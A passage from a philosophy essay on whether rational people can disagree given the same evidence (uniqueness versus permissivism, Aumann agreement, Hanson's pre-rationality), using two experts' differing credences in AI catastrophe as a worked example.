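The weight λ (unrelated to Carnap's λ) lies between 0 and 1, and someone with a higher λ is more willing to risk being very inaccurate for the chance of being very accurate. For a credence x of 0.5 or more, the better case is that the proposition is true, so the rule gives λ(1 − x)² + (1 − λ)x². This is the formula for an expected Brier score with λ in place of a credence, so for λ above 0.5 it is lowest at x = λ. By symmetry, 1 − λ does equally well. If λ is 0.5 or less, the best choice is 0.5, so a cautious person starts there. Someone with λ = 0.9 may start at either 0.9 or 0.1.

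Once evidence arrives, everyone should update by Bayes' rule. Horowitz asks why attitudes to risk should matter when people set their priors but never afterwards. Pettigrew replies that these attitudes continue to affect a person's credences through the prior, so using a risk-sensitive rule again would count the attitudes twice.

This account could explain how the two experts came to disagree. Suppose they consider only two possibilities, catastrophe and no catastrophe, and that λ is 0.5 for the concerned expert and 0.996 for the sceptic. She starts with a credence of 0.50 in catastrophe, and he may start with 0.004. They then receive the same evidence, and agree that it is four times as likely if there will be no catastrophe. Bayes' rule takes her to 0.20 and him to 0.001. In this example, the sceptic takes the greater risk of being very inaccurate.

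But the sceptic's attitude to risk would also have allowed him to start at 0.996, and the same evidence would then have left him at about 0.984. Pettigrew accepts that one person's attitude can permit such opposite credences. So attitudes to risk can explain why someone's credence is extreme, but not why it is extremely low. Pettigrew arrives at moderate permissivism by suggesting that some attitudes to risk are too extreme to be rational, but he doesn't say where the limits are. If λ could be no higher than 0.99, the sceptic's prior would be irrational.

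The starting credences also depend on how people divide up the possibilities. A cautious person who begins with ten possible futures, only one of them catastrophic, would start at 0.10 instead of 0.50. Pettigrew's six-year-old godson knew only the names of the three candidates in the 2020 American presidential election. He could give each a credence of 1/3, or give 1/2 to Joe Biden's winning and split the rest between the other two. Pettigrew once argued that the boy should divide his credence equally among the most detailed possibilities he could conceive of, but no longer thinks so.

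Attitudes to risk could therefore explain the experts' disagreement, though there is no evidence yet that they do. If they did, sceptics of AI risk should also tend to have unusually extreme credences about unrelated questions on which they have little evidence.

### The argument from deference

Greco and Hedden give another argument for uniqueness in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*. They argue that we call beliefs rational partly to indicate whom to trust. On their view, if you judge someone's belief rational, you should adopt it unless you have relevant evidence that they lack. An outsider who judged both experts rational, and had no extra evidence, would have to adopt both 0.20 and 0.001, which is impossible.

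Permissivists also struggle to explain why the outsider should defer to either expert. If the concerned expert gives more weight to simple theories than the outsider does, the outsider would have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence. Permissivists could say that people should defer only to experts who share their own standards. But people would then ignore rational experts with other standards just as they ignore irrational ones, so calling an expert rational would no longer help anyone decide whom to trust.

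Greco and Hedden make a similar argument about planning. In their example, a castaway has to decide how confident to be that the berries he finds are poisonous. If judging a credence rational on some evidence means planning to have it when you get that evidence, nobody can consistently judge two different credences in the same claim rational on the same evidence.

Levinstein (2015), in *Permissive Rationality and Sensitivity*, uses a weaker principle about deference. It applies only to someone who is certain that her own credences are irrational and doesn't know which others are rational. On the supposition that a particular set of credences is rational, she should adopt those credences, updated on the information that they are rational. If neither expert would change their credence in catastrophe on learning that both are rational, then on the supposition that both are, she should have a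 credence of 0.20 and also of 0.001. She can avoid this contradiction only by being certain that they aren't both rational. Pettigrew notes that this would make it irrational even to consider permissivism possible, which strikes him as too strong.

The philosopher David Thorstad responds that learning a credence is rational only permits you to adopt it and doesn't oblige you to. He compares this to a case where two people, John and James, are drowning and you can save only one. Learning that it is moral to save James only permits you to save him. If it obliged you to, the same reasoning would oblige you to save John too.

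Pettigrew finds the example helpful but incomplete, because Levinstein's principle concerns someone who knows she is in the wrong. If you had planned to save neither man, knew that this was wrong, and learned only that saving James was permissible, you would have to save James. *What Is the Value of Rationality?* (Pettigrew 2022) still concludes that the objection relies on a false principle of deference.

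The drowning case suggests what might be wrong with Levinstein's principle. If James is the only person you know you may save, you have to save him. Once you learn that you may save John instead, you can choose. Likewise, an outsider who knows she is irrational should perhaps adopt 0.20 if she learns only that 0.20 is rational, but when she learns that 0.001 is rational too, she should be free to choose either. Levinstein's principle extends an obligation that makes sense when she knows about one expert to the case where she knows about both. Permissivists who reply this way must accept that her final credence may depend on which expert she hears about first, which Bayes' rule wouldn't allow.

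Levinstein sketches a different response for permissivists. They could treat a prior's appeal to a particular person as some evidence that it is accurate, beyond the fact that it is rational. Each expert could then expect the prior that appealed to them to be more accurate than a rational prior picked at random. Levinstein admits that this idea needs a fuller defence.

### Schoenfield's challenge to uniqueness

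Schoenfield (2019), in *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality*, argues that defenders of uniqueness find it harder than permissivists do to explain why rationality is good for accuracy. Calling a credence "rotional", a word she invents, means judging that it fits the ways of forming beliefs you would choose if you cared only about accuracy. You must be able to specify these ways without words like "rational", and they can depend only on what is in a person's mind, so "believe all truths" doesn't qualify.

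Anyone who wants to be accurate has an obvious reason to be rational. But nobody's preferences about forming beliefs are detailed enough to determine a single credence in every case. For example, they don't settle whether to start believing that all flying frogs have yellow bellies after seeing 16 of them or 17.

Schoenfield imagines a missionary who brings a village of rotational people pills that will give them the uniquely rational credences. The village chief asks whether the pills will make him more accurate. The missionary can't promise this, since rational credences are sometimes badly wrong, so she argues instead that a rational person expects her own credences to be the most accurate, and that everyone therefore ought to expect the rational credences to be the most accurate.

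The chief sees that this doesn't follow, because a rational person may be unsure whether her credences are the rational ones. Suppose a reliable source tells her that she is always within 0.1 of the rational credence but matches it exactly only a third of the time. If her credence is 0.6, she should think that the rational one might be 0.55 or 0.65. She expects 0.6 to be the most accurate number, but this doesn't settle how accurate she should expect the rational credence to be, whatever it is. Defenders of uniqueness need a separate reason to think that rational credences are especially accurate. Schoenfield allows that they might accept this as a brute fact, but doesn't see why they should.

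The challenge weakens the third step of Horowitz's argument, since uniqueness no longer provides an easy answer to her question. But like Schoenfield's earlier argument for permissivism, it supports a narrow range of rational credences better than one wide enough to include both experts' credences. A concerned expert who prefers methods that take theoretical arguments seriously might find that all such methods lead to credences well above 0.001. And if her credence is exactly 0.20, she expects every other credence to be less accurate, so she might have to call only her own credence rational. Schoenfield prefers to let people set their own credence aside and ask what their other preferences allow.

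### Capricious permissivism

Schoenfield continues the argument with Horowitz and Sinan Dogramaci in a 2023 exchange, claiming that her opponents should already be permissivists. She argues that most people's credences are vague, closer to a range such as 0.4 to 0.7 than to a single number, and that someone with a vague credence doesn't expect any single credence to be the most accurate. If they use "rational" to express their views about what leads to accuracy, they should call several credences rational.

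Horowitz and Dogramaci reply that this kind of permissivism is unstable, and describe how someone might lose it:

1. Your credence is vague, from 0.4 to 0.7, so you count it and every number in that range as rational.
2. You adopt a credence of 0.6, just for fun. This seems harmless, because 0.6 looked no less accurate than your vague credence.
3. You now expect 0.6 to be more accurate than any other credence.
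4. You conclude that 0.6 is the only rational credence.

Horowitz and Dogramaci call this "capricious permissivism". You have changed your mind about whether the evidence is permissive without receiving any more of it. They admit that permissivists could compare this to learning to like broccoli, which changes what you find tasty without any mistake on your part. But they think "rational" is more useful as the name of a fixed standard, because we need to know whose word to trust.

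They illustrate this with an adviser who approves of a disciple's definite credences while her own are vague, and later settles on different numbers herself. When the disciple comes back with an opinion about life on other planets but has forgotten his evidence, she can't rely on that opinion, even though he used only methods she had approved. An adviser who believed in uniqueness would have said nothing about those credences, so her approval would mean more when she did give it.

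Schoenfield replies that the permissive adviser can make the same distinctions by calling credences required, permissible but not required, or irrational. The other adviser might also pick a number arbitrarily, since she has no reason to think staying vague is more accurate. Schoenfield suspects much of the dispute is about words, because people with the same opinions about the world should make the same decisions whether or not they accept uniqueness. Horowitz and Dogramaci mostly agree about decisions, but they see no use in saying "all of these are permissible" instead of "I don't know which of these is rational."

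Schoenfield is probably right about a single person with a vague credence, but the choice of words matters more when two experts have definite credences. Someone who says she doesn't know which expert is rational implies that at least one of them has made a mistake worth looking for, which someone who calls both credences permissible does not imply.

### What each camp can say to the other

If uniqueness is true and the experts share their evidence, at most one of them is rational. A concerned expert who is certain she has judged the evidence correctly must call the sceptic irrational. If she isn't certain, she can say only that at least one of them is irrational, possibly herself. The charge is milder than it sounds, because Greco and Hedden use "irrational" for anyone who falls short of an ideal that few people, if any, reach.

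If every coherent credence is rational, she can tell the sceptic, "You are rational, but I expect you to be less accurate." But she would have to say the same to a coherent person who was almost certain the world would end on Tuesday. Moderate permissivism lets her call that person irrational and the sceptic rational, provided that 0.001 is within the permissible range. *epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement* quotes Horowitz's remark that a main attraction of permissivism is that it seems to let people "agree to disagree" and still respect each other.

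Levinstein argues that this respectful reply commits the speaker to more than it seems. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally rational and have the same evidence, and Alice plans to keep her credence whatever his turns out to be. She must then think that, once she knows her own credence, learning his gives her no further evidence about the truth, even though she has no evidence that she is the better judge. Now suppose Alice has a credence of 0.6 in each of 500 propositions, Bob has 0.4 in each, and both consider the propositions independent. She is more than 99.999% sure that most of them are true, and he is just as sure that most are false. Each could bet their life savings on this while admitting that the opposite bet would have been equally rational.

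Levinstein concludes that Alice should change her credence at least a little when she learns Bob's, though they need not end up agreeing. This is compatible with permissivism because both could have been rational before they compared credences. If Levinstein is right, and the two experts know that they are equally rational and share their evidence, the concerned expert can still tell the sceptic that she expects him to be less accurate, but only after letting his credence affect her own.

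## Whether learning that both camps are rational favours either one

So far the two experts have only supposed that both of them are rational. Now imagine that an oracle, which is never wrong, tells them so. The concerned expert might take this as support for her own view:

1. My credence of 0.20 is rational.
2. A rational person expects her own credence to be more accurate than any other.
3. So I have reason to think that 0.20 is more accurate than the sceptic's 0.001.

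### An argument that both experts can use

The second step fails because its conclusion only restates her credence of 0.20. She expects a Brier score of 0.160 for herself and 0.200 for the sceptic only because she already thinks that catastrophe has one chance in five. Someone who had picked 0.20 at random would expect the same scores. The formula for her expected advantage, (p − q)², depends only on the two credences, not on how either expert arrived at them, so she still expects to win by 0.040, as she did before the oracle spoke.

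The sceptic can make the same argument with 0.001 in place of 0.20. If each expert adds "judging by my own credence" to the conclusion, both conclusions are true. Without those words, the argument still supports both conclusions equally, but they contradict each other because only one expert can be the more accurate.

A story in *epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement* shows what can happen when people overlook this. Four political philosophers hold four different theories, exactly one of which is true. A cruel god assures them that they are all rational, then makes each bet human lives on which theory is true. Each trusts his own standards and bets on his own theory, and three quarters of humanity dies. If each had set his own reasoning aside, he could have seen that three of the four rational views were false, and so that his own probably was.

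The article accepts that this doesn't apply to disputes with two sides, where neither side has a reason to think the other's view is more likely to be true than its own. A catastrophe will either happen or not, so the oracle's news doesn't count against either expert in this way.

### When news about rationality is evidence

Bayes' rule gives a more general test. Write H again for the hypothesis that a catastrophe will come, and R for the news that both experts are rational. Then:

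odds of H after the news = odds of H before × P(R | H) ÷ P(R | not-H)

Learning that both experts are rational is evidence for catastrophe only if both are more likely to be rational when a catastrophe is coming than when it isn't. If being rational means only having coherent credences and following Bayes' rule, it is hard to see why a coming catastrophe would make that more likely.

Learning that a credence is rational could be evidence about whether a catastrophe will happen, even though a catastrophe late in the century can't affect how people reason today. Levinstein gives the example of a basketball fan who watches the Bucks only when they play a weak team. His watching doesn't help them win, but it is evidence that they will. Similarly, a world heading for catastrophe might already contain more warning signs, which would make the sceptic's credence of 0.001 harder to defend. Learning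 that this credence is rational would then be some evidence of safety, and learning that 0.20 is rational would be some evidence of danger.

These effects could cancel. Suppose the concerned expert's credence has a 0.8 chance of being rational if a catastrophe is coming and 0.6 if it isn't, while the sceptic's has a 0.6 chance if a catastrophe is coming and 0.8 if it isn't. If the two are independent given the outcome, P(R | H) and P(R | not-H) are both 0.48, and learning that both experts are rational changes neither credence. If the sceptic's credence instead had only a 0.5 chance of being rational if a catastrophe is coming, the ratio would be 0.40 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.83. The concerned expert would go from 0.20 to about 0.17, and the sceptic from 0.001 to about 0.0008. This would favour the sceptic slightly, but the experts would still disagree widely.

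This kind of inference also mainly helps people who don't know the evidence. If the concerned expert has seen all the warning signs, she doesn't need the oracle to tell her that they exist, though it might help her if she is unsure what they imply together.

### Removing a suspicion of bias

The news can also matter to someone who has doubts about her own judgement. Philosophers call evidence about how reliable one's own thinking is higher-order evidence. Imagine that the concerned expert worries that working among people who fear AI has biased her. She would hold 0.20 if she were sure she was unbiased and 0.05 if she were sure she was biased, and she thinks there is a 30% chance of bias. Her credence should then be:

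0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.155

This follows a principle from Cowen and Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004). A rational person's estimate is a weighted average of the estimates she would make with and without some distorting factor. When the oracle tells her she is rational, she can rule out bias and return to 0.20.

This reasoning isn't circular, because she has learned something she didn't know. It also passes the likelihood test, since by her own reckoning she is 90% likely to be unbiased if a catastrophe is coming and 66% likely if it isn't. But the news only restores the confidence she lost by suspecting she was biased. If she had never doubted herself, her credence would have been 0.20 all along.

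The sceptic may regain confidence too. Suppose his credence in catastrophe would be 0.001 if he were unbiased and 0.05 if he were biased, and he thinks there is a 30% chance that he is biased. He starts at about 0.016 and returns to 0.001 when he learns that he is unbiased. The gap between the experts grows from about 14 percentage points to about 20, and her odds of catastrophe go from about 11 times his to about 250 times.

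Yet each expert has also learned that the other is rational, which can have the opposite effect. Suppose the concerned expert never doubted herself but thought there was an even chance that the sceptic was biased. If he was, she would ignore him and hold a credence of 0.20, and if he wasn't, she would count his low credence as evidence and hold 0.10. She therefore starts at 0.15 and drops to 0.10 when the oracle tells her that he is rational, because she no longer has a reason to discount his view.

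So the same announcement can push the experts apart or bring them closer, depending on whether they had been doubting themselves or each other. People generally seem readier to doubt others than themselves. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. If AI experts are like this, the announcement should more often bring them closer. No oracle told the participants in the 2023 collaboration that both camps were rational, but they spent two months learning how thoughtful their opponents were and barely changed their credences.

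### Why people don't call their own beliefs irrational

The first step of the concerned expert's argument is that her credence is rational, and most people would accept this about their own credences without an oracle telling them. Dorst argues that it is incoherent to believe something while believing that your belief is irrational. His example is "guns decrease safety, but it is irrational for me to believe that." Someone who believes both parts has to give up either the belief about guns or the belief that she is being irrational.

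Dorst went to a liberal university while an old friend took a job in a rural town, and anyone could have predicted how their politics would diverge. If predictable beliefs are irrational, then so are Dorst's, and he can't accept that and keep them. He could say that only his friend's beliefs were irrational, but he calls that special pleading. He prefers to say that both of them were rational.

A concerned expert who says that sceptics merely believe what their colleagues believe should expect sceptics to say the same about her. Calling both camps rational would spare her that embarrassment, but so would becoming less confident in her own view. Dorst considers becoming less confident in his own beliefs and says only that he isn't willing to give them up, which is no reason to think they are true.

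Dorst's argument also shows why it means little when members of either camp call themselves rational, since they would say so whether or not it was true. An expert can still coherently think there is a 30% chance that she is biased, provided that she has already lowered her credence to 0.155 to allow for it.

### If the experts have different evidence

How much the experts should learn from each other depends on why they disagree. If they have seen different things, each expert's credence gives the other evidence, because it sums up what that expert has seen.

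In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people who update by Bayes' rule and have a common prior cannot knowingly disagree. Having a common prior means that they would have the same credences if they had the same information. "Knowingly" means that their current credences are common knowledge, so each knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, and so on. They don't need to tell each other any of their evidence.

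Cowen and Hanson explain the proof with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away. Suppose John's credence that it was a Ford is x and Mary's is y, and let M be the set of possible situations in which this is common knowledge. John may have different reasons for his credence in different parts of M, but it is x in all of them. If he knew only that he was somewhere in M, his credence would be an average of his credences in those parts, which is also x. By the same reasoning, Mary's would be y. But if they both knew only that they were in M, they would have the same information and, because they have a common prior, the same credence, so x equals y.

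In the earlier example, the two experts share a prior of 0.016, and equally strong private evidence raises her credence to 0.20 and lowers his to 0.001. If each knows the other's prior, and the two bodies of evidence are independent given the outcome, she can work out from his credence how strong his evidence is, and he can do the same with hers. His evidence cancels hers, and both experts return to 0.016 without having described their evidence. This works only because each knows that the other is rational. If he had made up his figure, she couldn't infer anything about his evidence from it.

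Two people who pool their evidence don't always end up between their original credences. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* quotes an example from Hal Finney. Two coins have landed heads. You learn how the first one landed, another person learns how the second one did, and each of you reports a probability of 1/2 that both are heads. You can then both be certain that they are, because anyone who had learned of a tail would have reported 0.

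Real experts don't meet Aumann's conditions exactly, but Cowen and Hanson describe later work showing that much weaker conditions are enough. If John and Mary think there is a small chance that the other is dishonest or has misheard, their estimates can differ only by a correspondingly small amount. They don't need to be perfect Bayesians either. The theory also implies that neither should be able to predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own. If John says that the car is six years old and Mary then says three, she shouldn't be able to predict that his next estimate will be above three. People easily make such predictions in ordinary conversation, and anyone who followed the 2023 collaboration could have predicted that the concerned group's next forecasts would be well above the sceptics'.

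The result depends on the common prior. Cowen and Hanson suspect that people often disagree because each starts out believing that they reason better than others. John's prior favours his own judgement, but if he had been Mary, his prior would have favoured hers. Cowen and Hanson leave open whether such priors are irrational, but argue that disagreements based on them are dishonest, in the sense that people are breaking a rule they apply to others. We object when a school administrator favours his own son for an award, or when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest, because we don't trust self-serving judgement. Cowen and Hanson think people who disagree in this way are usually deceiving themselves rather than lying.

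It isn't clear that the two experts are guilty of this. The concerned expert may trust her judgement because she has spent years working with AI systems, and the sceptic may trust his because he has forecast well. They can show each other this evidence. But if they still disagree about which kind of experience matters more, Cowen and Hanson would say that this second disagreement needs explaining as much as the first.

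### If the experts have different priors

Aumann's theorem doesn't apply if the experts share all their evidence but have different priors. If the concerned expert knew the sceptic's prior, she could have worked out beforehand that he would arrive at a credence of 0.001. She would learn nothing new from hearing him say so, and would have no reason to change her own credence.

Many philosophers have thought that permissivism supports being steadfast. Thomas Kelly has argued that at least one conciliatory view depends on uniqueness, and Roger White, a critic of permissivism, grants that it seems to let people hold firm. David Christensen explains in an interview with 3:16 AM that a disagreement gives you less reason to doubt your own rationality if you and the other person may both be rational.

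White would object that if the concerned expert thinks 0.001 is just as rational as 0.20, it is arbitrary for her to keep 0.20. Schoenfield replies that people have their own standards for judging evidence and are confident that those standards will lead them towards the truth, so the expert's credence won't seem arbitrary to her. But this confidence is immodesty about standards instead of credences, and the sceptic can say the same about his own standards.

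Schoenfield accepts this and rejects the demand for independent support. In *Epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement*, she argues against a principle called Truth Independence. It requires you to become much less confident in your answer to a question if, setting aside your reasoning about it, there is a significant chance that you would get it wrong. When several views are rational, everyone would have to lose confidence and end up with the same attitude, so only one attitude would have been rational after all. Schoenfield concludes that permissivists must reject the principle. She also argues that nobody can justify their standards of reasoning without relying on them, so demanding independent support would make us doubt almost everything.

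Neither argument seems decisive for the two experts. A permissivist could keep the principle by saying that several credences are rational only until people find out about each other. And while nobody can check their memory without relying on it at some point, people can check, without assuming anything about AI, how theoretical arguments unsupported by real cases have turned out in other fields.

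Levinstein puts his objection to holding firm in terms of likelihoods. Write A for the concerned expert's credence and B for the sceptic's. To be steadfast, she must think that, for all values x and y:

P(B = y | A = x and H) = P(B = y | A = x and not-H)

Once a steadfast expert knows her own credence, she must think the chance of her opponent reporting any given number is the same whether or not a catastrophe is coming. It isn't enough for her to be the better judge, because a less reliable opinion can still add information. An election poll of 5,000 people is more useful than an independent poll of 500, but seeing both is better than seeing only the larger one. She must instead treat her opponent's credence like the result of a quick medical test, which a doctor ignores once the definitive result arrives.

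This would be a reasonable assumption if she knew his prior and they shared all their evidence, because his credence would then follow from things she had already taken into account. But nobody can calculate another person's credence in catastrophe from a list of what they have read. If his credence surprises her, she may have overlooked something or misapplied her own standards, so she has some reason to revise her own.

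### Being rational and being right

In *Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity*, Christensen thinks that much of this debate confuses being equally rational with being equally accurate. He imagines two detectives, Bruno and Callie, with long records of solving cases. When they have confidently disagreed, each has been right equally often. After they read the same file, Bruno becomes confident that Jocko did it, while Callie becomes confident of an incompatible conclusion. An oracle then tells them that uniqueness is false and that both their credences are rational.

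Christensen argues that Bruno may still have to become less confident. Callie's track record makes her opinion evidence about who did it, even if neither of them has made a mistake. A thermometer's reading can likewise give you a reason to change your mind about the temperature, even though a thermometer isn't rational.

He admits that this depends on Bruno's prior. If rationality requires only coherence and Bayes' rule, Bruno might have a prior on which the file points so clearly to Jocko that Callie must be wrong this time. But most permissivists think that some coherent priors are too strange to be rational. If all the rational ones require people to give weight to a record like Callie's, then everyone should be conciliatory towards people who are equally accurate, even though permissivism is true.

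The oracle assures each AI expert that the other has made no mistake, but it doesn't tell them what they most need to know, which is how often people who reason like the other turn out to be right. Bruno knows this about Callie from many past cases, but nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of catastrophe over a century.

Christensen also gives a reason to doubt that rational people are always immodest. Suppose he correctly sees that three claims he is very confident of logically imply a fourth, but an equally reliable friend disagrees. He believes he should have only middling confidence in the fourth claim while remaining very confident of the other three. These credences are incoherent, so if they are the most rational response, the proof that coherent people expect to be the most accurate doesn't apply to him. The two experts could face this problem if they disagreed about whether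 one step in an argument about AI follows from the others.

Even an expert who accepts that she should change her credence has to decide by how much. Mulligan (2019) argues in *The Epistemology of Disagreement* that philosophers shouldn't choose between conciliatory and steadfast rules in advance. Under a Bayesian model, people should change their credences in some cases and keep them in others, and the model can account for people who differ in ability or have influenced each other. Mulligan (2026) adds in *The Rational Response to Excessive Confidence* that existing conciliatory rules give the wrong results when people are almost certain.

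The 2023 collaboration included someone like this, a sceptic who began at one in a billion. Averaging that with 0.20 gives 0.10, almost the same as averaging 0.001 with 0.20, although one in a billion is a million times lower than 0.001. The geometric mean of the odds has the opposite fault, giving about 0.000016, so the sceptic's extreme confidence overwhelms the other person's opinion. A Bayesian would want to know how often people who give one-in-a-billion forecasts turn out to be wrong, which neither formula takes into account.

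### If the evidence is ambiguous

When evidence is ambiguous, you can learn a great deal from being told that your credence is rational. In Dorst's word-search model, when Haley hasn't found a word, her credence that the coin landed heads should be 2/3 if there is a word and 1/3 if there isn't. She can't tell which credence is rational. If her credence is 2/3 and an oracle tells her that this is rational, she can conclude that she has missed a word and that the coin landed heads.

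Something similar could happen when the experts read individual papers. The concerned expert might suspect that a report of a working safeguard has a flaw, even if she can't find one. Learning that her suspicion was rational would give her more reason to think the flaw exists. The sceptic could likewise learn that she was rational to suspect a flaw in an experiment that alarmed her. Both could be right, since they suspect different papers.

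Haley has words to find only when a coin lands heads, and Thomas only when it lands tails. Over a long series of coins, they should expect to become almost certain of opposite conclusions. Haley would probably end up confident that most coins landed heads whether slightly more or slightly fewer than half of them did, so her overall confidence is weak evidence about which it was, and learning that each step was rational doesn't make that evidence stronger.

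If the camps formed their views in this way, each should trust the particular flaws it has found more than its general impression of the danger. If Haley and Thomas worked on the same coins and shared the words they found, they would know the results of about half the coins, with no bias towards heads or tails. The camps could likewise exchange lists of the flaws they have found in specific studies.

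### How much to defer to other people

Gregory Lewis thinks that people should nearly always defer to an idealised consensus of experts and give their own opinion no more weight than that of one equally able person. He doesn't discuss AI. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges and have discussed all their evidence about whether a tree is an oak. Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. An outsider who knows only this should choose the average, 0.6. Over thousands of such trees, averaging would give smaller errors than always siding with the same person. Lewis thinks that Adam should choose 0.6 too. Adam's 0.8 already reflects his opinion of the evidence, such as the leaves, so if he used that opinion again to favour his own side, he would be counting it twice.

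But Adam knows more than the outsider, because he has heard Beatrice's reasons. If she had mistaken a beech leaf for an oak leaf, he might be able to tell. Gregory Lewis's argument is strongest when neither can find a mistake like this, which is roughly how the 2023 collaboration ended.

Gregory Lewis also suggests that people keep two credences, one "by my lights" and one "all things considered". The concerned expert could publish 0.20 as her own reading of the evidence but base her decisions on 0.10, after allowing for what other experts think. Publishing the first figure prevents double counting. If Beatrice announced 0.6 after listening to Adam, someone who averaged their public figures would count Adam's opinion more than once. An expert who kept both credences would expect the one she publishes to be less accurate than the one she acts on. The camps' published credences could also be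 further apart than the ones they act on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, rejects this kind of modesty. He accepts Aumann's theorem but points out that ideal Bayesians come to agree because each follows the evidence, including what the others believe, and not because they deliberately compromise. He also thinks that people should judge their own reliability by everything they know about how they reason. Modest people seem to him to consider only that they trust their own methods, which is true of any crank. By that standard, he argues, you should think there is about a one-in-three chance that you are asleep now, because dreamers also tend to think they are awake.

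Yudkowsky does defer to some people. His colleague Anna Salamon once advised him to improvise a lesson on ignoring sunk costs and see what happened. He instead spent about two months preparing a script, which failed. He now hesitates to disagree with her when she has heard his reasons and isn't persuaded, because he has learned that she is at least as good as he is at judging which of them to trust.

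Gregory Lewis would reply that most people who think they have a special reason to disagree with the experts are mistaken. In his experience, even unusually successful contrarians are wrong more often than they are right. Yudkowsky answers that he hasn't seen modest people do any better. Both would defer to someone who had proved more reliable, so they differ mainly about what to do when there is little evidence of who is more reliable, as with AI catastrophe. When experts are divided, Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer. This counts against a credence of 0.001, which is near-certainty that there will be no catastrophe, but it doesn't determine which higher credence to choose.

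A modest person also has to decide who the experts are, which Gregory Lewis admits can be difficult. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have said that nobody could soon build a bomb vastly more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. The AI experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave very different forecasts of extinction. Someone who wants to defer must first decide whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for this question, and the two camps disagree about that too.

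## Where each camp's starting assumptions came from

A safety researcher may think that knowledge of AI matters more than forecasting skill because she trained with other safety researchers. If she had spent those years in forecasting tournaments, she might now share the sceptic's view that forecasting skill matters more, and perhaps his credence in catastrophe too. The sceptic could say the same about his own career. Each then has to decide whether they can still expect to be more accurate than the other.

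### Hanson's test for priors

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks what a rational person can believe about the causes of her own prior. If she learned that an experiment on her brain was the only reason she was convinced that fleas sing, she should presumably give up the conviction. Hanson suspects it would also be irrational for her to be more optimistic than her sister just because she happened to inherit their mother's gene for optimism and her sister inherited their father's for pessimism.

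The usual Bayesian model has no room for such thoughts. It treats everyone's prior as fixed and known to all, so nobody in the model can wonder how likely she was to get a different one. Hanson therefore adds an earlier stage, at which an imaginary "pre-agent" stands in for each person and doesn't yet know who will get which prior. The pre-agent's credences, called a pre-prior, cover this question as well as ordinary ones. Different people can have different pre-priors, but each person's prior must fit her own. Write q for her pre-prior, P₁ for the prior she gets, and P₂ for the prior someone else gets. Then, for any event E:

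q(E | she gets P₁ and the other person gets P₂) = P₁(E)

Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality. Her prior must give the credences that her pre-agent would reach by learning who got which prior. Since P₂ doesn't appear on the right, the other person's prior tells her nothing more about E once she knows her own. The condition also covers the case in which the two people swap priors:

q(E | she gets P₂ and the other person gets P₁) = P₂(E)

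If she thinks E is equally likely in both cases, the left sides of the two equations are equal, so P₁(E) = P₂(E). Two people can therefore have different priors about E only if each thinks the probability of E given a swap differs from its probability without one.

Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite or infinite. Both try to be good Bayesians, so they attribute the disagreement to their different priors. Neither can then believe that their priors were just as likely to have been swapped in a finite universe as in an infinite one. The astronomer who favours a finite universe must think that she would have favoured an infinite one only in situations where an infinite one was more likely. She must also think that her colleague's prior is correlated with the truth only to the extent that it is correlated with hers, and he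 must think the same about her prior. Ordinary genetics supports neither of them, because inheritance works in the same random way for both.

The result still holds when everyone takes the same background information into account, so it applies to AI experts who have read the same papers. Suppose that, on their shared evidence, P₁ gives catastrophe a probability of 0.20 and P₂ gives it 0.001. To be pre-rational, the two experts must give these answers:

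| Who has which prior | Chance of catastrophe by the concerned expert's pre-prior | Chance of catastrophe by the sceptic's pre-prior |
|---|---|---|
| She has P₁ and he has P₂ | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| She has P₂ and he has P₁ | 0.001 | 0.20 |

She must think a catastrophe is 200 times less likely if they have each other's priors, and he must think it is 200 times more likely. If her pre-prior treats the two arrangements as equally likely, Bayes' rule commits her to a 99.5% chance that she, rather than he, would get the more worried prior if a catastrophe is coming. But whatever might make AI dangerous in 2080 hardly determined which of two young people took a job at a safety laboratory.

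The laboratory-trained expert could reply that laboratories teach better judgement than forecasting tournaments do. If so, outsiders have a reason to trust people who trained there, but that isn't enough to make her pre-rational. If chance decided which of the two experts went to the laboratory, the danger from AI is the same whichever of them went, and the swap result requires their priors to agree. To be pre-rational, she would have to give the laboratory's way of thinking the same weight even if she had become a forecaster instead.

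Much of what people get from their training is information, which Hanson counts as evidence, not as part of the prior. The test therefore doesn't count against a researcher who is worried because she has watched models misbehave. It applies to the differences that remain after the experts have shared what they know, such as how much weight each gives to theoretical arguments. A standard Bayesian's prior never changes, so if colleagues changed how she weighs arguments without giving her new information, that was closer to altering her mind directly than to teaching her.

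### Whether people should accept the test

Coherent people can fail Hanson's test, so he needs a reason beyond coherence for requiring them to pass it. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a blog post he wrote twelve years after the paper, he imagines that someone used a brain probe to change your prior at random. You would probably want to change it back. Some origins of a prior are therefore worse than others, and Hanson thinks a rational person's prior should be consistent with what she believes about its origin.

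In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski discusses an objection from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about Hanson's paper. In Dai's example, a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will give heads a probability of 2/3 or 1/3 on other tosses. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to believe that the programmer's toss indicates how other coins will land, which is absurd. Dai concludes that pre-rationality assumes a rational creator. Hanson replied that he only wants people to consider the information in how they were created.

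Demski sides with Hanson about the robot. The robot breaks no law of probability, but something is wrong if it knows that its opinion came from a coin toss and keeps it anyway. Its immodesty doesn't help it notice the problem. With a credence of 2/3 in heads, it expects a Brier score of 0.222 from that credence and 0.250 from a credence of 1/2. If the coins are fair, its average score will be 0.278.

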